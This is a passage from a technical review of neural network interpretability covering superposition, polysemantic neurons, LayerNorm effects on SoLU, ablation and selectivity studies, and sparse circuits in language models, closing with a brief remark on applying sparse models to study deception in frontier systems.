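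A shortage of neurons is only part of the explanation. Even with twice as many neurons as features, about 65 neurons each fired for most features. The number of such neurons grew with the size of the input, from 33 for an input of 32 numbers to 130 for an input of 128. Jermyn and colleagues found that these neurons mainly compute a linear function that adjusts how confident the network is in its answers. Since that function involves all the features at once, adding more neurons to the network presumably wouldn't eliminate the ones that compute it.

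Rarity also had the opposite effect to the one Elhage and colleagues had found. More frequent features led to fewer monosemantic neurons, and almost none remained when about 128 features were present at once. This is probably because the network receives its features already compressed, so frequent ones become hard to tell apart before they reach the neurons. The MLPs of a language model read from a residual stream that probably holds many features in superposition, so they may face both problems.

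Wider layers also need more computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to reduce it by leaving out connections at random, but the loss rose so much that ordinary layers did better with the same amount of computation. A review of the field, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), concludes that building monosemantic models may be impractical until orders of magnitude more computing power is available. The Sparse Transformer needed only an eightfold increase in MLP weights, but this was only on children's stories.

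Elhage and colleagues had suggested in 2022 that a network could avoid superposition if its size were measured in arithmetic operations instead of neurons. Superposition reduces the number of neurons a network needs, but most neurons are idle on any given input. If a network did computation only for the neurons that fire, it could split a polysemantic neuron into one neuron for each feature without any extra computation. Mixtures of experts partly achieve this by skipping whole blocks of idle neurons.

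Overlap also makes the network easier to attack, because small changes to other features can add up to a false signal for an important one. In the toy models, vulnerability to such attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. It closely followed the number of features per dimension, which *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (2025) uses as a baseline for its measure of superposition. Training on attacked inputs reduced the overlap, but removed it completely only when the attacks were 80% as large as the input. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) also studies this connection in the same kind of toy model. Training for robustness might therefore make features easier to separate without any target pattern, though toy models are weak evidence for that.

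### How LayerNorm restores what SoLU shrinks

With softmax linear units (SoLU), the problem comes from the LayerNorm that follows them, which can enlarge the spread-out features they have shrunk. LayerNorm subtracts the layer's average activation from every neuron and divides the results by their standard deviation. (It also applies a learned scale and shift, which this example leaves out.)

Consider two features in a layer of four neurons. One sits on a single neuron and the other is spread over all four, and both start with a length of 2:

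| Stage | Concentrated feature | Length | Spread-out feature | Length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 2 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 |
| After SoLU | (1.42, 0, 0, 0) | 1.42 | (0.44, 0.44, −0.06, −0.06) | 0.63 |
| After LayerNorm | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) | 2 | (1, 1, −1, −1) | 2 |

SoLU leaves the concentrated feature more than twice as long as the spread-out one. LayerNorm then makes their lengths equal again and restores the spread-out feature to exactly its original vector.

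When both features are present, the input is (3, 1, −1, −1) and the output is about (1.73, −0.50, −0.62, −0.62), nearly the same as for the concentrated feature alone. The spread-out feature moves the output by only about 0.1, although by itself it produces an output of length 2. Elhage and colleagues hypothesize that in real models, too, features aligned with neurons dominate when they are present, and other features have a large effect only when the aligned ones are absent.

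The algebra shows how much of SoLU survives. SoLU divides x·exp(x) by the same total for every neuron, and LayerNorm's output doesn't change when all its inputs are divided by the same number. Therefore

LayerNorm(SoLU(x)) = LayerNorm(x·exp(x)).

Large values still grow relative to small ones, because exp(x) rises quickly. But the denominator, through which neurons suppress one another, changes only the activations that people inspect, not the ones the next weights receive. Raters in the SoLU study looked at activations before LayerNorm, so they judged the layer where it looked cleanest.

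To find out whether features were hidden this way, the researchers compared passages at different levels of activation before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that had seemed interpretable, many more passages failed to fit the apparent meaning after LayerNorm, especially at weak activations. One researcher sorted about a thousand passages for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right", especially as descriptions of body parts. Weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to these words after LayerNorm than before. He knew which set each passage came from, and he tested only one neuron this way, but the researchers considered the difference too striking to result from bias.

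We would expect some increase even without hidden features, because LayerNorm amplifies any activity in a quiet layer, including noise. Models also needed LayerNorm to recover the performance they lost with SoLU alone, which is stronger evidence that the hidden activity matters. This evidence is still circumstantial, as Elhage and colleagues acknowledge, because they originally added LayerNorm to help with training. A more direct test would be to set a trained model's weak activations to zero before LayerNorm and measure how much worse its predictions become.

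A hard limit on the number of active units prevents a network from hiding information through rescaling. In the Sparse Transformer, the eight surviving activations go straight to the output weights, and rescaling cannot recover the information in an activation that has become zero. Softer patterns still allow this kind of hiding. The KL penalty for speech, for example, compares only each unit's share of the layer's activity with the phone map, so a network could double all its activations on noisy recordings without changing the penalty, and later layers could use the difference.

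### What cross-entropy rewards

Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron in a one-layer language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. These rarely occur together, so superposition could explain why they share a neuron. But Bricken and colleagues argue that such neurons would appear even without it. They trained models in which only one neuron could fire at a time, which rules out storing features as overlapping combinations of neurons, and found that individual neurons could still be polysemantic.

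Their explanation uses a model with a single neuron that either fires or doesn't. The data contain four features, A, B, C and D. Exactly one of them is present at a time, and each is always followed by its own token. If they are equally common, we can compare two choices:

- If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts A's token correctly. When the neuron is silent, the model has to divide its probability equally among three tokens, at a loss of ln 3. This happens three quarters of the time, so the average loss is ¾ ln 3 ≈ 0.82.
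- If the neuron fires on both A and B, the model always has two equally likely tokens to choose from, and the loss is ln 2 ≈ 0.69.

The neuron with two meanings gives the lower loss because an on/off signal conveys the most information when it is on half the time. A neuron that responds only to a feature present on 1% of tokens can lower the cross-entropy by at most 0.056, while a neuron that fires on half of all tokens can lower it by up to 0.69.

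The preference disappears if training minimises squared error instead. If the neuron fires only on A, the model predicts one third for each of the other three tokens when the neuron is silent, with a squared error of (2/3)² + (1/3)² + (1/3)² = 2/3. The neuron is silent three quarters of the time, so the average error is 0.5. If the neuron fires on A and B, the error is always (1/2)² + (1/2)² = 0.5. This agrees with Bricken and colleagues' statement that squared error may give the same loss for both solutions. It may also help explain why Jermyn and colleagues found readable networks without increasing the loss, since all their tasks used squared error.

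Language models train on cross-entropy loss, so Bricken and colleagues concluded that no change of architecture will make them fully monosemantic. But the example depends on the features being equally common. If A makes up half the data and the other three features a sixth each, a neuron that fires only on A gives a lower loss (0.55) than one that fires on both A and B (0.61).

The advantage of polysemantic neurons here also depends on having very few neurons. With two neurons, of which at most one can fire, the best possible loss is ½ ln 2 ≈ 0.35. The model can reach that loss if one neuron fires only for A, the other fires only for B, and neither fires for C or D, so giving a neuron two meanings no longer helps. With three neurons, the loss can fall to zero while every neuron has a single meaning. Polysemantic neurons regain their advantage when useful features greatly outnumber neurons,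 even though the features don't overlap as directions.

The Sparse Transformer also trains on cross-entropy, yet it has high interpretation scores. This may still fit the argument, because the model has 8,192 neurons in each layer for a narrow range of stories, so its shortage of neurons may be mild. By comparison, the one-layer model that Bricken and colleagues mainly studied has 512 MLP neurons for a far more varied collection of text.

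The limit of eight also gives the Sparse Transformer more freedom than a limit of one. A neuron for hunger and another for the word "to" can together predict "eat", so neither has to predict it alone.

The scores that Korznikov and colleagues report are also compatible with some polysemanticity. A score of 0.866 could mean that the descriptions missed about 27% of the active passages, and a second meaning that causes only weak firings would hardly affect the scores. Bricken and colleagues ruled out only full monosemanticity, so these neurons can be much more readable than ordinary ones without contradicting that result.

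The models that Korznikov and colleagues released can be used to test whether width is decisive, because they range from 256 to 16,384 neurons per layer with the same limit of eight active neurons. If cross-entropy favours mixed meanings because there are too few neurons, scores should be much lower in the narrow models, and the difference should be clearest when raters include weak activations.

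### Compressing a readable layer

Korznikov and colleagues also used their model to study how polysemantic neurons form. They distilled the middle layer's MLP, which has 8,192 neurons, by training an ordinary MLP with 1,024 neurons and no limit on activity to reproduce its outputs. The smaller MLP copied the original fairly well, with a normalised squared error of 0.078.

To find which dense neurons corresponded to each sparse neuron, the researchers averaged every dense neuron's activation over the tokens on which the sparse neuron fired. They then scaled these averages to sum to one. About 20 dense neurons accounted for 80% of the total for a typical sparse neuron. In the opposite direction, about 150 sparse neurons accounted for 80% of the total for a typical dense neuron. The two numbers are consistent, because 8,192 sparse neurons with 20 links each make about 164,000 links, or 160 per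 dense neuron.

One dense neuron shows what this means in practice. The four sparse neurons that influenced it most have unrelated roles:

- One fires on "own" and promotes words for body parts.
- One fires on "they" and promotes verbs.
- One fires on "together" and promotes "again" and "in".
- One fires on "upon" and promotes expressions of time.

The figure of 150 may be too high. When a sparse neuron fires, up to seven others fire on the same token, and the averages can't separate their effects. A dense neuron that responds only to "upon" would also seem to respond to any sparse neuron that often fires alongside it.

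The same difficulty affects another finding, that sparse neurons that often fire together have more dense neurons in common. The distance between their shares averaged about 0.29, compared with 0.44 for pairs that tend not to fire together, on a scale where 0 means identical shares. At least part of this difference comes from the measure, because two sparse neurons that always fired together would have identical shares whatever the smaller MLP had learned. In the toy models, by contrast, features that occurred together tended to get separate dimensions.

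The weights provide evidence that doesn't depend only on these averages. Korznikov and colleagues used each dense neuron's shares to calculate a mixture of sparse weight vectors, then compared it with the neuron's real weights. The cosine similarity was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the pairs. They conclude that a polysemantic neuron's weights are a linear combination of the weights of the sparse neurons it encodes. This overstates the result, because a cosine of 0.60 means the mixture accounts for only about 36% of the squared length of the weight vector.

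The distillation used only squared error, so polysemantic neurons can arise without pressure from cross-entropy. The narrower layer may not be the only cause, because the smaller MLP also had no limit on how many neurons could fire. Distilling the sparse layer into an ordinary MLP with all 8,192 neurons would separate the two possible causes. The ordinary language model with that width had a low interpretation score, which suggests that the missing limit matters as well.

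Engineers often distil large networks into smaller ones to save computation, and they normally check whether the outputs stay the same. The experiment also implies that a network could pass this check after losing nearly all its readable neurons.

Even someone who knew every feature in a compressed layer would have trouble interpreting the connections between them. In the example with three colours in two neurons, the directions for red and green have an inner product of −1/2. Reading the colours back therefore involves a negative connection from red to green, which exists only because the directions overlap. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) study such connections in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* and consider them a central problem for describing how a model works in general, beyond explaining single outputs.

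### Why the form of the activity doesn't determine its meaning

Even if a layer has enough neurons, no later step undoes the pattern, and nobody compresses it, a network trained to fit the pattern without labels may still learn the wrong features. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues gave the best-known proof of this problem in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2019). They studied networks trained on unlabelled data in the hope that each unit would represent one underlying factor, such as the size or colour of an object.

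The theorem applies to data generated by two or more independent factors z, with density p(z) = Πᵢ p(zᵢ). For such factors, there are infinitely many invertible functions f for which f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, although each component of f(z) depends on every factor. If the true process turns z into a picture g(z), another process could start from z′ = f(z) and compute g(f⁻¹(z′)). Both processes produce the same pictures equally often, so it is impossible to tell from the pictures alone which factors are the true ones.

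For example, let s and b be the size and brightness of a disc, measured as deviations from the average, and assume that they are independent and follow the standard normal distribution. Now define

u = (s + b)/√2 and v = (s − b)/√2.

The variables u and v are also independent and also follow the standard normal distribution. A network with units for u and v describes the discs just as well as one with units for s and b, but each of its units mixes size with brightness. The proof extends the argument to other distributions by stretching each factor until it follows a normal distribution, rotating the result, and reversing the stretching.

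Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models on seven datasets. The training methods generally produced the statistical properties that their losses rewarded, but the researchers found no reliable way to tell, without labels, which models had separated the true factors.

If a label-free penalty for a target pattern depends only on the activations of one layer, its average R is the same for z and f(z), because they have the same distribution. This is true of a penalty for a smooth grid as well as one on total activity. Which solution the network learns then depends on other factors, such as what it can easily compute and what the task rewards.

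Limits on what a network can compute can prevent it from hiding its features. If the true factors are sparse and the network can mix them only linearly, the mixing is easy to detect. For example, a 45-degree rotation turns (1, 0) into about (0.71, 0.71), so two units are active instead of one. For sparse factors, the functions in the theorem have to be non-linear, and a network may have no simple way to compute them.

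The theorem also assumes continuous factors, and rare features that are either present or absent are harder to mix up. Suppose two independent features are each present 10% of the time. Both are absent in 81% of cases, only the first is present in 9%, only the second in 9%, and both are present in 1%. Any invertible recoding that preserves these probabilities either changes nothing or swaps the two units, so each unit still represents one feature. If each feature were present half the time, all four cases would have a probability of 25%, and 24 recodings would preserve the probabilities. In some of them, a unit would be active when exactly one of the two features is present.

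Sparse patterns are therefore more likely to produce meaningful units than the theorem alone suggests, if the features are rare and roughly independent. But real features often depend on each other. "Dog" and "bark" tend to occur together, so a sparse layer might reasonably use one neuron for both. Locatello and colleagues ask researchers to state which assumptions or labels their methods rely on, but they don't claim that learning the true factors is impossible.

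A classifier or language model is trained on correct outputs, which are a kind of label, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly. But correct outputs don't determine the hidden units either. Jermyn and colleagues trained networks with the true features as the target outputs, and the networks reached the same loss with hidden layers that ranged from mostly monosemantic to mostly polysemantic.

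## Does the network rely on the readable units, and does an ordinary network have them already?

If a network can reach the same loss with readable or unreadable hidden units, it can also contain both and rely mostly on the unreadable ones. Finding out whether the output depends on a unit requires altering the network to see what changes, because observing activations doesn't show what causes the output. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025), a survey of research on the inner workings of networks, calls these two approaches intervention-based and observation-based methods.

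Interventions also work on ordinary networks, which is a problem for anyone who proposes a target pattern. If an ordinary network already has small groups of neurons that control particular behaviours, researchers might be able to find them with better analysis, without reducing accuracy or widening the network.

### What an intervention can show

In an ablation, researchers replace a unit's activation with a fixed value, such as zero, and measure how the network's performance changes. If a neuron's activation always lies between 3.9 and 4.1, setting it to zero gives the next layer an input that never occurred in training, so performance may drop for reasons that have little to do with the neuron's role. Mean ablation uses the neuron's average activation instead, which removes only the information about the current input. The choice between zero and the average matters less in the Sparse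 Transformer, where nearly all neurons are at zero on any given token.

Researchers can also steer a single unit, for example by doubling its activation, and check whether the output changes as the unit's description predicts.

For a circuit, the ratios F and C from the Sparse Transformer test whether it is sufficient (it works alone) and necessary (the network fails without it). Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, use the same two measures, called faithfulness and completeness, but first subtract the score that remains without any units. If m is the score on the task, then

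faithfulness = (m(circuit alone) − m(nothing)) / (m(full model) − m(nothing)),

where m(nothing) is the score with every unit ablated. Completeness is the same fraction with m(model without the circuit) as its first term. The ideal values are still 1 and 0. Suppose a model prefers the correct verb form by 6 points. The preference falls to 1 point with everything ablated, to 5 with the circuit alone, and to 2 without the circuit. Faithfulness is then 4/5 = 0.8, and completeness is 1/5 = 0.2.

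Ablation can miss important units. If two neurons both detect full stops and the next layer needs only one of them, removing either changes nothing, although the network depends on the pair. Total accuracy can also hide an effect. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, mention a 2018 study in which removing units that respond mainly to one class lowered accuracy on some classes but often raised it on others, leaving the total unchanged. Their more basic objection is that ablation removes a unit from a network that learned its other weights with that unit present, so it can't show whether networks need to learn such units at all.

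### Turning selectivity up and down

To answer that question, Leavitt and Morcos put selectivity into the loss. They worked with convolutional networks that classify images, and averaged each unit's activation over all positions in an image. A unit's class-selectivity index is

SI = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest + ε),

where μ_max is its average activation on the class that activates it most, μ_rest is its average on all other classes, and ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. A unit that averages 3 on cats and 1 on everything else has an index of 0.5. The index runs from 0 (no preference) to 1 (one class only).

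Training then minimises

L − α · (average SI),

with the average taken first within each layer and then across layers. A positive α rewards selectivity, and a negative α penalises it. This is activation regularisation with a target for how selective units are, instead of where they are active.

The main experiments used ResNet18, a network with 18 layers, and Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes. Leavitt and Morcos trained 20 networks for each value of α:

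| α | Average selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (ordinary training) | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | no detectable difference from ordinary training |

A unit with an index of 0.35 responds about 2.1 times as strongly to the class that activates it most as to the others. At 0.12, the ratio is only 1.3. The network could therefore lose most of its selectivity for particular classes and still classify images as well as before. Accuracy fell more and more as average selectivity dropped below about 0.10.

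The two-point improvement is less general. ResNet20, trained on the ten classes of CIFAR10, didn't improve, but its selectivity could fall by a factor of about 2.5 with no effect on accuracy, and by a factor of about 20 with a 2% drop. In VGG16, reducing selectivity fivefold lowered accuracy by 0.5%. ResNet18 may have improved because the penalty reduced over-fitting, as many kinds of penalty can.

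A network could avoid the penalty by storing its class detectors as directions across several units. Leavitt and Morcos checked this by searching for the rotation of each layer's activations that maximized the index. The maximum fell as the penalty grew stronger, so the penalty had not simply moved the selectivity to other directions, but in the last two convolutional layers the maximum hardly changed. Some class information must remain near the output in any case, because the final layer has to predict the class from it.

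Rewarding selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested. In ResNet18, accuracy fell to about 25% at α = 5. Many units in ResNet20 died, meaning that they no longer responded to any image, but this didn't explain the loss, because a modified activation function that kept every unit alive didn't restore accuracy. The units also hadn't become selective by ceasing to respond to most images. At α = 0.7, ResNet20 had already lost 5% in accuracy, while most of its units still responded to over 80% of the images.

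One plausible reason for the harm is that early layers work better with features that many classes share. The first layers of a standard ResNet18 have 64 filters, too few to give each of 200 classes its own. But rewarding selectivity only in the last three layers also lowered accuracy immediately, which a shortage of filters explains less well.

The result doesn't show that every pattern that makes units more selective is harmful. The part templates for animal images also push each filter towards one category, but some networks with them were more accurate, perhaps only because of an extra layer. Limiting the number of active neurons is a different case, because the units in these experiments stayed active on most images.

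### A class is not the only thing a unit can stand for

One objection to Leavitt and Morcos is that a unit can have a clear meaning without favouring one class. A detector for vertical edges responds to pictures of nearly everything, so its index is close to 0. Conversely, a unit that fires only on ten cat pictures has an index of 1, though it misses almost all cats and may respond to something else those pictures share.

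Leavitt and Morcos accept the distinction. They cite a 2018 study by Ukita, which found that networks with more orientation-selective units generalised better and that ablating the most orientation-selective units did more damage than ablating others. They describe orientation as a less abstract property than class. Rafegas, Vanrell and colleagues (2017), in *Understanding trained CNNs by indexing neuron selectivity*, also found that colour selectivity and class selectivity follow opposite patterns, with class-selective neurons mostly in the deeper layers.

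But this reply applies only to some concepts. Suppose fur appears in every picture of 100 of the 200 classes and in none of the others, and a unit's activation is 1 when fur is present and 0 otherwise. The unit's index is about 0.34, close to the average in the ordinary ResNet18. A network with an average of 0.12 can't have many such units. The experiment therefore suggests that a network can manage with few clean detectors for concepts closely tied to class. It doesn't test whether a network needs detectors for concepts that occur equally in all classes, such as edges or lighting.

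*On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (Ranadive, Thakurdesai and colleagues, 2023), a later study that Leavitt and Morcos co-wrote, examined when selectivity matters during training. It used the larger network ResNet-50 and the full ImageNet collection. Selectivity rose sharply in the first epochs (passes through the training data), then fell again in all but the last of the network's four modules. Penalising selectivity from the start made the final network significantly worse, but penalising it only from epoch 5 onwards made little difference.

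The ablation results were similar. Removing class-selective neurons did more damage early in training than later. In the early and middle modules, it always did less damage than removing random neurons, but in the last module it did more. Ranadive and colleagues speculate that the network behaves almost linearly early in training, so its later layers can use crude class detectors in the earlier layers as a shortcut.

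So a readable unit can be a leftover from early training that the finished network barely uses. The timing of a penalty also matters to designers, because one that harms a network when applied from the first step may be harmless if it starts a few epochs later. These results don't fully agree with the earlier ones, in which ResNet18 improved under a penalty applied throughout training. The two studies used different networks and different data, so it is hard to tell which of these explains the disagreement.

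### Small circuits in ordinary neurons

Many researchers turned to sparse autoencoders because they believed the neurons of ordinary language models were too tangled to form small circuits. Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, which has about 459,000 MLP neurons.

The researchers tested the model on subject-verb agreement. After "The parents", the model should give "are" a higher probability than "is", and after "The parent" it should do the reverse. Harder versions put another noun between the subject and the verb, as in "The secretaries near the cars". For each of four sentence types, the researchers used 300 pairs of sentences to find a circuit and 40 new pairs to test it by mean ablation.

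Ablating every neuron separately would take too long, so they estimated each neuron's effect as

Δv · ∂m/∂v,

where Δv is the difference between the neuron's activations on the two sentences and m is the model's preference for the correct verb. If a neuron goes from 1 on "parent" to 3 on "parents", and m rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, the estimate is 0.4. A method called RelP calculates the derivative in a copy of the model whose non-linear steps it replaces with linear ones. This needs one backward pass through the network instead of the ten that Arora and colleagues used for the older method, integrated gradients. The final tests all used the original model.

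With RelP, about 200 neurons gave nearly perfect faithfulness and completeness, and according to the abstract, about 100 are needed to control the behaviour. Circuits built from sparse autoencoder features were no smaller, and Arora and colleagues conclude that ordinary MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as those features. They count a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, so the number of different neurons may be lower.

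Earlier comparisons had favoured autoencoders partly because of a weak baseline. As that baseline, they used the MLP's output, the vector it adds to the residual stream, instead of the activations of its hidden neurons. Circuits in the output vector were about 100 times as large as circuits in the hidden neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest that this is because the hidden neurons form a privileged basis, while the entries of the output vector don't.

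These circuits make up about as small a share of all MLP neurons as those in the Sparse Transformer. A circuit of 200 neurons contains one in 2,300 of Llama's MLP neurons, and the Sparse Transformer's median circuit of 12 neurons contains one in 3,400 of its own. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but the figures show that a small circuit alone is not evidence that a target pattern has worked.

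A second experiment used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?", where the model must get from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin. For the Dallas question, an automatic search found 257 influential neurons. The researchers picked 23 whose automatically written descriptions seemed particularly meaningful and sorted them into six groups, including "Texas" and "say a capital". Steering five of the groups changed the model's top answer in line with their names. For example, suppressing the "Texas" group made the model name the capital of another state.

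Changing the activation of just one neuron in the "say a capital" group switched the top answer from the capital to the state on most of the 50 questions. An ordinary network can therefore rely on single neurons whose role is understandable.

This still falls short of a readable network. The researchers chose the 23 neurons for their clear descriptions and left 234 influential ones unexplained. They also chose a steering strength for each group, so the results show each group at its best. The neurons in a small circuit can also have more than one meaning each. A neuron that helps with verb agreement may do several unrelated things in other sentences.

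The number of connections is a further obstacle. Starting from the 1,000 most influential neurons, Arora and colleagues needed about 100,000 connections to reach a faithfulness of just over 0.8. A diagram of that size is too large for anyone to read, so they propose grouping neurons automatically and improving the descriptions.

### Testing the tools where the answer is known

Another difficulty with analysis after training is that researchers normally can't check whether a tool has found the units the network uses. The Sparse Transformer makes this check possible because the correct decomposition of every MLP output into neuron vectors is known.

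Korznikov and colleagues used this to compare two tools that approximate a layer's output as a sum of a few learned directions. A sparse autoencoder computes the sum from the output itself, while a transcoder computes it from the layer's input and so has to imitate what the layer computes. They trained both on the model's middle layer with the correct settings of 8,192 directions and eight active at a time.

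For each true vector vᵢ, they found the most similar learned direction rⱼ and averaged the similarities:

(1/N) Σᵢ maxⱼ cos(vᵢ, rⱼ).

| Tool | Similarity to the true vectors | Normalised squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoder | 0.709 | 0.010 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.465 | 0.038 |

A perfect tool would have a similarity of 1. Even random directions would score about 0.24, because among 8,192 directions in 256 dimensions, one usually lies fairly close to any given vector. A cosine of 0.709 corresponds to an angle of 45 degrees, and 0.465 to 62 degrees.

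The autoencoder reproduced about 96% of the variation in the layer's output, yet its directions were mostly far from the vectors the layer adds. Judging such tools by their reconstruction error can therefore be misleading. The conditions were unusually favourable, because the output was a sum of eight vectors from a fixed list and the autoencoder had the right number of directions to represent that list exactly. With an ordinary model, researchers don't know whether such a list exists or how long it is.

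Korznikov and colleagues think an autoencoder can find directions that help rebuild the output but have no role in the computation. A transcoder is more constrained, because it must also predict from the input when each direction is needed.

The transcoder has an advantage in this test because its form closely resembles that of the layer it imitates. To check whether this explains the gap, the researchers repeated the experiment with 4 and 16 active directions and with two other sparsity rules. The transcoder did better every time, for example 0.661 against 0.378 with 4 active directions. An exact match of form is therefore an unlikely explanation, but all the variants were still sparse networks with one hidden layer, like the MLP itself. The gap might be smaller in an ordinary model, where hundreds of neurons fire together.

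Analysis after training can still be useful despite these figures, because learned directions can predict or steer a model's behaviour without matching its neurons. But it takes an intervention to support the claim that the network computes with such a direction, and reconstruction error is weak evidence for it. A built-in pattern avoids this doubt because people read the same units the network uses to compute its output.

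### Sparse connections

Limiting activity leaves the connections between neurons dense, and the 100,000 connections in Llama show why that matters. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the connections instead. (This OpenAI team is not the Gao and colleagues who surveyed interpretable language models.) They trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. They gradually tightened the limit until only about one weight in 1,000 was non-zero in the sparsest models. They also allowed only a quarter of the activations at each point to be non-zero, so the results don't come from sparse weights alone.

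To measure readability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, each with two possible answers. In one, the model must close a string with the same quotation mark that opened it. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at or below 0.15 with everything else mean-ablated. Circuits in a sparse model were about one-sixteenth the size of those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code. Ablating only the circuit severely damaged performance, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

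The factor of 16 is partly a result of the training target, because training removed connections by setting their weights to zero, and Gao and colleagues measure a circuit by counting its nonzero weights. If 20 neurons feed 20 others, a dense model has 400 connections between them, while a sparse model may have only a few. The smaller number helps a reader, since a zero weight needs no explanation, but it doesn't show that the remaining connections are easy to understand.

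The researchers spent about a day studying each of three circuits, chosen because they seemed simple. The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes (neurons and other single channels) and nine connections. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. Later, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines whether the string closes with a double or single mark.

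A circuit for counting brackets allowed a much better test. The model has to close a list with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. According to the researchers' analysis, it detects opening brackets, averages this signal over all the preceding text, and closes two lists if the average is high enough. Two opening brackets give an average of 0.2 among 10 tokens, but only 0.02 among 100.

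If this is right, the model should close too few brackets when a nested list is very long, and too many when an unmatched bracket appears in a comment before a simple list. Both predictions were correct. The mistake with long lists also occurred in dense models of similar ability, so it wasn't specific to sparse training.

This comes close to the convincing test of a pattern, because the researchers used what they had learned about the network's internals to predict errors on new inputs. However, no second group tried to predict the same errors from the model's outputs alone, and the prediction covers one narrow skill. It is still better evidence of understanding than any score based on descriptions.

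The circuits are less isolated than they appear in their diagrams. The string circuit's four main components have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses nine. The bracket circuit's six main channels have 283 connections, and parts omitted from the simplified account have another 1,217. Some units in the string circuit also respond to other things in the training data. In the more complex tasks, concepts were still spread over several units.

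*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* uses an automatic procedure to describe single weights. Among non-zero weights with a large effect on the loss, the procedure found descriptions that held up on new text for up to 20–30% in weight-sparse models, compared with 0–3% in dense models. This supports the claim that sparse training helps, but at least 70% of the influential weights in the sparse models still lack such a description.

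### From the sparse model back to the dense one

Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues therefore tried to use a sparse model to explain an existing dense one. They trained the two models' layers to correspond through bridges, which are small networks that translate between dense and sparse activations before every attention layer and every MLP. The bridges had to translate accurately and also let a computation switch from one model to the other partway through without much effect on the final prediction.

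The researchers then changed a unit in the sparse model and carried the change across the bridge to the dense model. In the string task, they took text that began with a double quotation mark and set the unit that tracks the type of mark to the value it would have for a single mark. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. In a second task, changing a unit that tracks whether a line of code should end in a colon also had the expected effect, but it was weaker.

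This shows that the sparse model can be used to find directions that matter in the dense one, but not that the dense model uses the same circuit. Gao and colleagues note that each bridge amounts to a sparse autoencoder whose hidden units are the sparse model's activations. An autoencoder can rebuild a layer's output well without finding its true vectors, as Korznikov and colleagues' did. Such a mismatch is less likely here because computations must also be able to switch between the models, but the only interventions so far are on two simple tasks in a four-layer dense model. Gao and colleagues call the results preliminary.

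Another way to connect the two is to make a trained dense model sparse by further training. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) does this to attention layers. In GPT-2, the resulting circuits overlapped with those of the original model by only 40% to 50%, which is reliably above chance but means that much of the computation had changed. The paper presents this change as intended, because the purpose is to reorganise the computation into something simpler. That is reasonable if people are going to use the sparse model, but about half of what the sparse circuit shows may be wrong as an explanation of the original.

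### Use in the largest models

Gao and colleagues write that their method cannot feasibly train interpretable frontier models from scratch or fully explain existing ones. Wider models gave a better combination of ability and readability, but the researchers had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research for AI safety, describes the same limit as unsolved and the computation required as still substantial.

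Researchers have used target activation patterns in larger models, with softmax linear units in models of up to 50 billion parameters and named concepts in Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion. None of these is a current frontier model, but developers may use such patterns without publishing the fact.

Schug points out that the mixtures of experts already in wide use still activate billions of parameters for each token, so they are no substitute for a limit of eight neurons in a layer. Arora and colleagues suggest that this design and other recent changes to MLPs may still be making ordinary neurons sparser, and that interpretability research could benefit without developers changing anything. They offer this as a possible explanation for the small circuits they found, but haven't tested it.

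Gao and colleagues propose two ways around the cost. One is to train a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3, a 2020 language model, and look for connection patterns that might recur in larger models. The other is to build a bridged sparse model for a single important kind of behaviour, such as deception or refusing requests, instead of everything a frontier model can do. To use such a model as evidence of safety, researchers would have to show that its circuit for deception matches the frontier model's.
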